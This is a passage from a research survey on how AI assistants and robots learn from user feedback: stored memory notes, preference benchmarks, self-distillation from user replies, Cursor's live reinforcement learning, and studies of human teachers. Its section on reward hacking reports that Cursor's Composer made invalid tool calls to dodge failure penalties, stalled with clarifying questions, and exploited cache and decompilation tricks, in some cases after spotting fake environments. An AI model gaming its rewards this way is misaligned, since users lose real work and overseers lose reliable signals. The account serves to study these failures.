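reply = model(weights, stored notes + current conversation)

If a user complains about an unwanted reminder, the complaint affects the rest of that conversation because it is in the prompt. To extend the effect to later conversations, the software around the model saves a note, such as "Don't send reminders I haven't asked for", and adds it to their prompts. The model's weights stay the same, so the note changes nothing for other users, and deleting it restores the earlier prompt.

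In *Why Bother Me Again*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of keeping a record of the user. In file memory, a language model condenses older conversation into a single document, and the assistant reads the whole document every time. The other three keep a database. One stores the user's original messages, and the other two store notes that a language model writes. All three turn each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve up to ten entries whose numbers are closest to those of the user's latest message.

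Users also correct an assistant by editing its drafts. Unlike a rejected suggestion, an edit shows what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) proposes turning these edits into a written description of the user's preferences. If someone keeps deleting the greeting and breaking paragraphs into bullet points, the description might be "short, bulleted, no greeting", and the software adds it to the prompt for the next draft. The method looks for patterns across many edits because a single edit may apply only to one document.

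Edits can be a misleading guide to a user's preferences because people start from the assistant's draft. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a user who wanted text for young children edited a description of hot dogs. The new version suited children but kept the draft's question-and-answer format, which the user had never asked for. A system learning from that edit could wrongly infer that the user prefers that format.

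The number of edits is not a reliable guide to how well a text fits the user's preference either. The same paper compares three short texts about hot dogs: two haiku that fitted the preference and a plain sentence that did not. Turning the first haiku into the second took 17 edits, but turning it into the plain sentence took only 16. Developers can also use edits to change a model's weights, an approach that *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses mathematically and the next section covers.

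### Do assistants use their notes?

Li and colleagues tested whether assistants apply what users have taught them in earlier sessions. A language model played four users based on television characters. Each user had 99 sessions with the assistant, spread over four fictional months. The users had preferences, such as how much the assistant should explain and when it should act without asking. They revealed these through their reactions and never named the exact setting they wanted. Some preferences differed between work and private life, and five per user changed during that time.

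| What the assistant had | Chose the right setting | Right both at work and in private, where these differed | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three database systems | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct setting in its prompt | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time, so the databases were almost useless for this purpose. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder from the assistant, and all four systems had stored the objection. When the assistant next had to decide how readily to contact this user, one database returned the old reminder but not the objection, and the other two returned unrelated facts about past events. The assistant chose wrongly with all three. A search based on the latest message finds entries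 about the same subject, but a complaint about the assistant's manners could matter whatever the subject. In a sample of decisions, a relevant preference reached the assistant in only 7 of 334 cases with the databases, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory.

File memory avoids the search, but it loses the context in which a preference applies. In a private session, one user asked to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant usually followed it at work too, where the user wanted related topics organised together. Because of such errors, file memory did worse than no memory when work and private preferences differed.

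An assistant may choose the right setting and still not follow it. For five of the settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies met the standard after the assistant had been told the setting and had chosen it correctly. In one case, the assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section giving three reasons for its answer.

Four simulated users cannot show how often real people have to repeat themselves, and an annoyed person might state a preference more bluntly than the simulation allowed. The comparison between systems is more trustworthy, because all the systems were tested with the same simulated users and tasks.

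### When a correct note gives a bad answer

A note can be accurate, current and in the prompt, and still not suit the situation. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the user has only enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn. For the second situation, Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the urn coffee when given four replies to choose from, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

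The eight models in the test chose the right reply in both situations for 23.6–66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, both answers were appropriate in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs, and both used the preference in 71.0–92.0%. The strict scoring counted even implicit use of a preference and excluded answers that covered both possibilities. Giving the models fewer notes did not solve the problem, so a crowded prompt is not the main cause.

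Misapplying a user's preference can be dangerous if it leads an assistant to leave out a warning. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions whose answers needed a warning or another critical fact. With neutral notes about the user, 4–16% of answers left out at least one such fact, depending on the model. When the notes also included "Prefers short, simple answers", the figure rose for every model, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

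Short answers could still be complete. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, the same Gemini model once gave a 23-word answer that included the warning to keep it at a distance. Cahyono also tried two remedies in a harder version of the test. Instructing the models never to leave out important information mainly made them state that they had left something out. Four of the five models restored more of the missing facts when they first listed what the user must know, without seeing the profile, and only then adapted the answer.

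### What a readable record is good for

A user who opens the record and finds "one task at a time" can add "at home" in a few seconds. But reading the record would not have revealed the problem in Cahyono's experiment, because the note "prefers short, simple answers" was true and looked harmless. Users need to see how a note affects answers as well as what it contains, for the same reason that Kulesza and colleagues wanted their message classifier to show the effect of every correction.

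Deleting a note also doesn't fully remove the information if the original conversation or another summary still contains it. SocialBot's source tags address this well, because withdrawing a conversation removes every fact that depends only on it. A language model that condenses months of conversation into one file may not keep track of which conversation each sentence came from.

Systems also need a rule for notes that conflict or go out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for flattery caused by an assistant's memory of its user, also tests whether the assistant follows a newer preference over an outdated one. Preferring the newest note makes sense when someone has changed their mind, but not when both notes are true in different settings. Companions store contradictory facts in separate contexts and consult only the relevant one. Assistants could do something similar by saving each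 preference with its date and setting, although the *PairPref* results suggest that models would still need to get better at judging when a preference applies.

Keeping one user's notes in a separate file does not make them private, since anyone who gains access to the file can read them.

### The cost of sensing emotion

The Ulm and Magdeburg design needs information far more sensitive than a preference for short answers. To judge how a user feels, Biundo and Wendemuth propose combining tone of voice, choice of words, facial expression, gestures, posture and physiological measurements. The system would also store each person's typical emotional patterns to help interpret these signals. Their overview gives no figures for how often the system would read emotions correctly. Users also could not check this part of their profile as easily as a preference for short answers, because few could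 tell whether a change in their voice several days earlier meant frustration.

Sensors also pick up people who never chose to use the system. *Companion-Technology* (Biundo, Höller and colleagues, 2015) describes a ticket machine that monitors whether a customer is addressing it, talking to someone nearby or using a phone. The machine ignores speech that is not meant for it, but it has to observe those conversations to filter them out.

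The Northwestern kiosk also uses a camera to detect whether someone is speaking to it. To comply with Illinois biometric law, it does not try to recognise anyone's face or voice and stores no biometric data. Northwestern University expects the Teams version to build models of individual users instead, because people identify themselves by logging in. A login is enough for the system to remember what someone likes to drink without using a camera.

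## Updating language models from users' replies

An assistant that saves a complaint as a note has to find and apply the note every time it is relevant. Training can instead build the lesson into the model's weights. But ordinary conversations contain no labels, scores or corrected answers, because people type whatever they want to say next.

When a language model gives a bad answer, the user's next message often shows what was wrong. Suppose someone asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". The model can usually fix its answer at once, but the correction lasts only for that conversation.

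### Scoring the old answer again

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn the model's grasp of the complaint into a training signal. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. In their method, self-distillation, a model learns to imitate itself as it behaves once it has seen the user's reply:

1. The model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The program records the probability of each token.
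2. The user replies.
3. The program adds the reply to the original request, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. The model then scores the same answer again, without writing a new one.
4. The program compares the two probabilities for each token and updates the weights.

The signal for token yᵢ is

signal = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Here π is the model's probability, x is the conversation up to the request, and o is the user's reply. A positive signal makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one less likely.

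Suppose that after "YES" the model gives a comma a probability of 60% and stopping 40%. When it also sees the complaint, it gives the comma 5%. The signal for the comma is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.60), or about −2.5. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" itself from 80% to 88%, the signal for "YES" is about +0.1. Training therefore makes the comma less likely and leaves "YES" almost unchanged. Stopping becomes more likely because the probabilities must add up to 100%. With a step size of 0.5, one update on the comma would cut its probability from 60% to 36%, though real training takes much smaller steps.

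An ordinary reward would give the whole answer one bad score, which would discourage "YES" along with the rest. The token-by-token signal works more like a correction, even though the user never wrote a better answer.

In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then changed the subject by asking "What is 27×4?" The signals were close to zero throughout the email, because the question had no bearing on how the email should be written. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. These examples were hand-picked, so they show how the method can behave but not how often it does so.

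### The test on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection filtered for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. The conversations contained about 50,000 replies to an assistant. The table gives the models' scores on three benchmarks before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge how often the answers beat a reference model's, adjusting for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow exact instructions. The hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 test mathematics and coding.

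| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after further training on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

All four models improved on the first two benchmarks, which is some evidence that the method works in general. Most of the gains are small, however. Qwen3-8B's improvement on IFEval, which has 541 prompts, is about six more correct answers. The big gain is Qwen3-4B's on AlpacaEval, but the same model got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less reliable at inferring what a reply implies about the earlier answer.

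The training data were also off-policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of the answers came from an older, weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

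Filtering helped, but the method did not depend on it. With an equally large random sample of conversations, Qwen3-8B still rose from 49.3 to 50.7 on AlpacaEval, though its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. None of these benchmarks measures whether the people who wrote the replies would have preferred the new answers.

### The link to what users want

Alignment researchers often suppose that each user has a hidden reward function, which measures how much that person values an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive a link between this reward and their signal. Averaged over the replies a user might send, the signal for a whole answer y is

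average signal = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the hidden reward and Z is a normalising term. The derivation needs two assumptions, which they call idealised. One is that users are more likely to send replies that bring them more reward, in an exact exponential relationship. The other is that the model treats a reply as evidence about the answer, in accordance with Bayes' rule.

Under the second assumption, training would have the opposite of the intended effect in the YES or NO example. Suppose long and short answers are equally common, and the user complains about length after half of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, the complaint raises the probability that the answer was long from 50% to 98%, so training on that probability would reinforce the long answer. The real method avoids this by prompting the model to use the message as a guide, so the model treats the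 complaint as an instruction.

Z is also a problem because it depends on the answer, so it does not cancel out in a comparison of two answers. If people sent the same replies whatever answer they received, the signal would be zero even if some answers were far better than others. The benchmark results are therefore a better reason to take the method seriously than its link to the hidden reward.

### Cursor's loop for code suggestions

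Self-distillation is still mainly a research method, at least for users' replies. Cursor has trained models on its customers' reactions in a commercial product. (SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the editor now goes by the name Grok Build.)

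It started with Tab, its code-suggestion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted Tab to make fewer bad suggestions, which meant teaching it when to stay silent. They illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts,

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

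Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 0.15 on average, and showing one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. Tab therefore scores best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on the suggestion's length. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had filtered out weak suggestions with a separate small model, whereas Cursor trained Tab itself not to produce them.

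The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old version made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. Programmers would get about as much help, with about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions. This is a clear benefit, but it doesn't show that Tab had become better at predicting code.

### Cursor's loop for a coding agent

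Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so there is more to learn from than a key press. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop that Cursor was running in March 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version of Composer.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
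3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for anything that has got worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the loop begins again.

Most coding models learn in simulated projects, where the computer is fairly easy to imitate but the person giving the instructions is not. Learning from real use removes the need to imitate that person, but the rewards are noisy, so training needs large batches of interactions to make any progress. One round of training takes about five hours.

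Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. If these are relative changes, 100 dissatisfied messages became about 97. That could matter in a product with many users, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased people regardless of the quality of its code. Measures such as kept edits are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are a weak test of whether the reward is well chosen.

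A coding agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one score at the end does little to show which step was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a remedy that closely resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. If Composer tries to use a tool that does not exist, the training program inserts a hint at that point listing the tools that do. It then trains the model, for that step only, towards the probabilities it gives when it can see the hint. The hint comes from Cursor's training system rather than a user, but the model learns from it in the same way.

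### Broken tool calls and endless questions

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Composer did this in at least two ways.

Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs programs through commands called tool calls. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. If success scores +1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by keeping examples with invalid calls and treating them as bad examples. If an invalid call scores −1, a real attempt has a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of success.

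The second case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often reasonable, as when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to ask the user questions when an edit was risky, and this reward gave it no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, which would otherwise have dropped steeply.

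Both problems come from the score assigned to doing nothing. A score of 0 works well for Tab because the user hasn't asked for a suggestion. But a user who asks Composer to fix a bug is worse off if it does nothing, which a score of 0 doesn't reflect.

### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can have a flaw. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are annoyed when a shortcut fails, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw that can be fixed.

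This is true only if the annoyance affects the reward or someone at the company learns of it. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor's software had discarded that example. Cursor's own monitoring caught the problem with the clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when it doesn't.

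Cursor also caught cheating in simulations, where there were no users to complain. In one practice task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a function deleted from a project, and it worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of third-party software. Cursor found both tricks with monitoring agents. Its experience therefore suggests that monitoring matters more for catching cheating than whether the users are real.

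There is better support for the narrower claim that training on real work removes one difference between practice and use, which is that practice environments are fake. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get more reward.

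Users can also object only to what they notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, while a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Some people reply politely to failures, and many enjoy flattery, as the trouble with ChatGPT in 2025 showed. Live use therefore protects well against shortcuts that quickly get in people's way, provided the system records their reactions, but poorly against those that people like or cannot see. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages, which would give users finished results to judge but fewer chances to give feedback.

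### One reply, several lessons

Cursor turns reactions into a score, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use the whole reply. Both methods treat a message as one lesson, although people often mix several things in one message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that corrects a fact, points out a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. A model that learned all of this as a general rule might start using kitchen analogies in its explanations for everyone.

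Their method, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and sorts each part by its relation to the original request:

- Fix: every fully valid answer must meet this requirement. The factual correction and the length limit belong here.
- Spec: an answer could be valid without it, but the user would like it. The kitchen analogy is an example.
- Null: it gives no reliable guidance on how to improve the answer, like the request for a poem.

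The language model itself sorts the parts of users' replies, following fixed written criteria. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of the parts as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. If these proportions are about right, only a fifth of what people write in reply should change how a model answers by default.

SLIFT then trains two adapters on top of a frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix parts by self-distillation. Its training minimises

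distance from the model that has seen the Fix parts + λ × distance from the original model

so it moves towards the corrected behaviour without drifting far in other respects. λ sets how strongly the original model holds it back. The second adapter, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer. It decides either to keep the answer or to apply a refinement, in which case it describes what is missing and the Generalist revises once. During training it learns from the Spec parts, but in use it has to judge from the request and the answer alone.

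On MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole replies raised it only to 49.6. SLIFT raised the score of the larger Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2, while self-distillation on whole replies lowered it to 48.7. These scores are averages over five runs, and the gaps between SLIFT and the alternatives are much larger than the variation between runs.

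Li and colleagues also trained Ministral3-14B on 15,000 examples of real feedback and removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The full version scored 69.7% on IFEval, up from about 65.9% before training. Sending the Spec parts through the Generalist as if they were general rules gave 67.6%, hardly better than the 67.3% from discarding them. Training the Specialist only on examples that needed a refinement gave the worst score, 57.6%, well below the untrained model's, presumably because the Specialist kept changing answers that already followed the instructions. This suggests that a system that learns from complaints also needs examples of answers that should be left unchanged.

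In the same work, Li and colleagues found that real users give a model much less useful feedback than simulated users do, which is a reason to be careful with all experiments on simulated users. They had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. The simulated feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for the real feedback. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap.

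### One model for everyone or one for each user

Most of the training described so far changes a single model that many people share. Sharing provides plenty of data, but people want different things. Suppose 70% of users want short summaries and 30% want detailed ones, and a summary scores +1 if it suits the user and −1 if it doesn't. A shared model that can't tell which users want which scores 0.4 on average if it always writes short summaries, and 0.16 if it writes short ones 70% of the time and detailed ones otherwise. Training therefore pushes the model towards always writing short summaries, even if the other 30% keep complaining. SLIFT does not solve this, because its Specialist can't distinguish between two people who make the same request and get the same answer.

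The alternative is to give each user some weights of their own. *WASP* (2026) does this with LoRA, a common type of adapter that stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter eight columns wide needs 65,536, or about 0.4% as many, so a company could store one for each user. Each user's adapter changes with new conversations, while the shared network stays frozen. *WASP* is designed so that the resources needed for an update do not grow with the user's history.

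Training a language model to suit one user can work quickly, at least in simulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model did as well as, and sometimes better than, a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt. This is plausible because assistants often fail to follow a preference even when it is in their prompt. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

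In the first of these tests, the same language model simulated the user and judged the summaries, so the trained model may partly have learned to write summaries that this particular model would judge favorably. Real users would give vaguer replies, and many would not have 200 conversations about the same kind of task.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) combines written notes with personal weights. Its method keeps a set of hypotheses about what the user wants and adds them to the prompt. It then trains the model by self-distillation, using the user's next message as Kleine Buening and colleagues do. The version of the model that sees that message and the version being trained both read the hypotheses, so the second can learn the better answer without needing background knowledge that only the first has.

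When each person has their own adapter, a bad lesson affects only that person, and deleting the adapter restores the shared model. But the user cannot open an adapter and remove one mistaken preference, as they could with a note. Personal adapters are also harder to test. Cursor can test each new version of Composer before anyone uses it, but a company with a million personal adapters would have a million versions to check after every update.

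Pooling people's data also creates a privacy risk that deleting a personal file does not remove. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division, released in July 2026. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it from programmers' interactions with agents. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor employees later investigated whether SpaceX had received confidential data for AI training.

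Jackson and colleagues are exploring a level in between, with versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A company's programmers tend to follow the same conventions, and together produce far more feedback than any one of them. The company could test a single version, though that version would still follow the majority when a programmer disagreed with the house style.

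## How people teach, and the errors they make

Every method described so far depends on someone noticing that the system has done something wrong. That person needs some idea of why it happened, has to choose a response the system can learn from, and has to give it in time, and they have to keep doing this for weeks or months. People make errors at every step, and the system's design affects how many.

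### Noticing an error in time

Crayons laid its classification over the photograph, which made errors easier to see than in most learning systems. According to Amershi and colleagues, most of its users said that, as they worked, they looked for the parts it had got wrong.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures made of two paper shapes. A house, for instance, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour, and both shapes could be any size. The teacher laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking.

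The 24 shapes on the table make 552 possible pairs. Only 16 of those are houses. When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught their concept exactly. On average, people also overestimated how well Simon had learned, which leads them to stop teaching too early. They could have tested Simon on any pair, but to find what it hadn't learned, they would have had to think of the pairs they had forgotten.

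As a system improves, its users check it less often and become less likely to notice its mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in one answer in 20 and its user checks every second answer, catching one mistake per 40 answers. Later the assistant makes a mistake in only one answer in 200, and the user, who now rarely sees one, checks one answer in ten and catches one mistake per 2,000 answers. Corrections have become fifty times rarer, although mistakes are only ten times rarer. Graham's mail filter had the same problem once its owner stopped opening the junk folder.

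A person who notices a mistake still needs time to react. If an operator needs one second to see the problem and take over, a robot that takes 20 steps a second, as PHIL's did, will take 20 bad steps first. PHIL's preview was long enough to cover that delay. Delay matters less for praise and blame, because the program can allow for it, as Deep TAMER did.

### Understanding what the learner has learned

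People teach according to how they think the learner works, and they are often wrong. In an account from Georgia Tech, Cakmak compares teaching a robot to training a dog, which is difficult because dogs don't learn as humans do. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) warns that people who think of a robot as human-like will teach it as they would a human, and may give it wrong examples or teach it the wrong skill.

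In Simon's task, a sensible human example can be nearly useless. Suppose the teacher starts with a large pink triangle above a small green square and calls it a house. Each of the six features (the size, shape and colour of each piece) may or may not matter, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. If the teacher then changes one feature and says whether the result is still a house, the learner finds out whether that feature matters and can eliminate half the rules. Six such examples, one for each feature, leave exactly one rule.

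But someone asked for an example of something that is not a house might well choose a small yellow circle above a large orange triangle. A child would probably find this example clear, but it differs from the first house in every feature, so it rules out only one of the 64 rules, the one that calls everything a house.

A learner can help its teacher by asking questions, since these reveal where it is uncertain. In a pilot study, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* had the robot Simon ask questions using gestures. In the larger study, each participant taught Simon in four ways: without questions, with a question after every label, with occasional questions, and with questions only when the teacher invited them. Simon asked about the pairs on which its remaining rules disagreed most. It reached higher accuracy and needed fewer labelled examples with any of the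 three kinds of questioning than without questions.

The sessions were not significantly shorter, however. People now underestimated what Simon knew, and went on teaching after it had finished learning.

Some people found the version with constant questions easy, one of them "because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or left out. Summarising the study, Amershi and colleagues write that the questions weakened people's understanding of how the robot learned, and that some participants reported losing track of what they were teaching. The comments support this better than the measurements do, since people estimated Simon's accuracy more closely when the robot asked questions than when it didn't. Perhaps teachers learn from a question what Simon is unsure about at that moment, but stop keeping track of everything else when all they do is answer questions.

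In this comparison, everyone taught without questions first, and each version used a different concept. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or an easier concept.

A robot can also choose questions partly to show the teacher what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) models a person who draws conclusions from the robot's last few questions. If every option the robot offers keeps the stacking distance as small as possible and only the height varies, the person concludes that the robot has already learned about distance. The robot can use this model to pick questions that give the person an accurate picture of its learning.

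Displays are the more direct approach. In *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025), people taught a robot to sand a box. Those who saw visual feedback in a headset found it clearer what the robot had learned, how it was learning and when to stop demonstrating, but they also reported more mental workload. People rated the clarity themselves, and their ratings may not match what they understood.

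*A Human-Centered Perspective on Interactive Robot Learning*, by Beierling and Vollmer, also measured the robot's performance. The 48 participants either watched a robot arm learn minigolf, taught it through several kinds of feedback, or taught it the same way with an augmented-reality view of how it was learning.

| Group | Median attempt with the first hit | Median number of hits |
|---|---|---|
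| Watched only | 39.5 | 2 |
| Taught | 24 | 13 |
| Taught with the augmented-reality view | 14.5 | 9 |

The group with the view gained the most understanding and tended to get its first hit sooner, but finished with fewer hits than the group without it. Beierling and Vollmer suggest that trying to understand the robot may distract people from training it. With about 16 people per group, the difference between 13 and 9 could also be due to chance. Either way, the study does not support the idea that people who understand a robot better will automatically teach it better.

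### Choosing a response

People who can choose how to teach use several kinds of signal, though researchers tend to study one at a time. Tasneem Kaochar and colleagues had people teach a simulated drone to find cargo boats, tell them apart from fishing boats and check them for radiation. The teachers thought a computer program controlled the drone, but a hidden person did. They could demonstrate a procedure, point out examples of a concept, give up to three happy or frowning faces as feedback, or test the drone. *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011) reports that the 44 participants' teaching styles varied considerably. According to Amershi and colleagues, none of the participants taught by feedback alone.

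The timing of feedback helps to explain this. *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues, 2011), an early report on 12 people, divided each lesson into three parts. Demonstrations and examples were spread evenly, but only 7.5% of the happy and frowning faces people gave as feedback came in the first part, and 62.5% came in the last. People explained the task first, then used praise and blame to refine what the student had learned. With a method such as TAMER, people can teach only through praise and blame, so they have to start with what they would normally use last. That may be why some of them press the praise key to mean "do this next".

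The learner's behaviour also changes how people teach. In an earlier pilot with a small wheeled robot, again secretly controlled by a person, teachers' instructions grew more complex while the robot made no mistakes and simpler after it failed. Teachers whose robot couldn't reply resorted to step-by-step commands, much like a computer program. In another pilot, teachers who could type freely called the same object a "block", a "box" and a "cube" without explaining that the words meant the same thing. This is easy for people to handle but would be hard for a system that stores each word as a new concept. The two pilots included only eleven pairs of people in total.

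Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, tested whether a wider choice helps the robot. Their 33 participants had no special knowledge of robotics, and they too taught a robot arm to play minigolf. In each of 40 rounds, the arm made two shots and the person marked which was better. One group could do only that. The other group had six more options:

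- mark a shot as a guide for later ones
- mark a shot as one to avoid
- demonstrate a shot by moving the arm
- change how much the robot experiments
- change the speed of the shot
- save a good version and go back to it later.

The group with more options had a median of 26.5 hits and the other group had a median of 5, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The group with more options also scored its first hit after 17.6 rounds on average, compared with 34.6 for the other group.

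People were poor judges of which options helped. They liked marking shots as guides, but Beierling and Vollmer found no measurable link between marking shots and the number of hits. Reducing the robot's experimentation and increasing its speed were associated with more hits, but the causation may partly run the other way, since people have good reason to turn down experimentation once the robot is already hitting the hole.

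The algorithm's published settings suggest one reason guides did so little. When the program works out what to try next, it normally gives a good shot from the previous round about 61% as much weight as the newest preferred shot. If the user marks the newest shot as a guide, the older one gets only about 8% as much. Marking a promising near miss as a guide can therefore nearly remove an earlier hit's influence on the robot's next attempt, which users could not have known from the signpost on the button.

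### Teaching people to teach

One can also train the teacher instead of adapting the robot. The advice to Simon's teachers would be to change one feature at a time. Physical skills are harder to put into words, so *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) sets out a trial that uses a headset. Twenty novices practise demonstrating a task with a prism, 30 times in each of three phases. One group sees the correct path, angle of contact and speed for the movement, while the other practises the same amount without this help.

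Everyone then demonstrates without guidance, and the researchers train new robot policies on these demonstrations. They also use a cube, which was not part of the guided practice, to see whether the skill carries over. This is a better test than asking people whether the lesson helped, because it measures what the robot learns and separates the effect of instruction from that of practice alone. With so few people, only a large effect would show up. Experts must also specify the path and the limits for each robot and workspace, so the guidance would suit a factory better than an owner who wants to teach a household robot something new.

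### When teachers are inconsistent

People can disagree even on a simple verdict. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, reports a check in which two people judged whether the assistant had completed the user's main task. They agreed on only 62% of the samples. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Some conversations had no clear task (a user might only have typed "Hi"), and the sample was not typical of all conversations, so this is not a general error rate. Still, a program trained on one person's verdicts would learn something rather different from a program trained on the other's.

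One person's scores can also drift, because the person has to keep each new score consistent with all the earlier ones. Beierling and colleagues cite an experiment in which people teaching a Pepper robot a cup-and-ball game found it easier to compare two attempts than to score them. For this reason, Beierling and colleagues had the players in their own minigolf study compare shots.

Learning algorithms can tolerate some errors. Simon counted how many examples each rule fitted and kept the rules with the highest count, so one wrong label did not necessarily make it discard the right rule.

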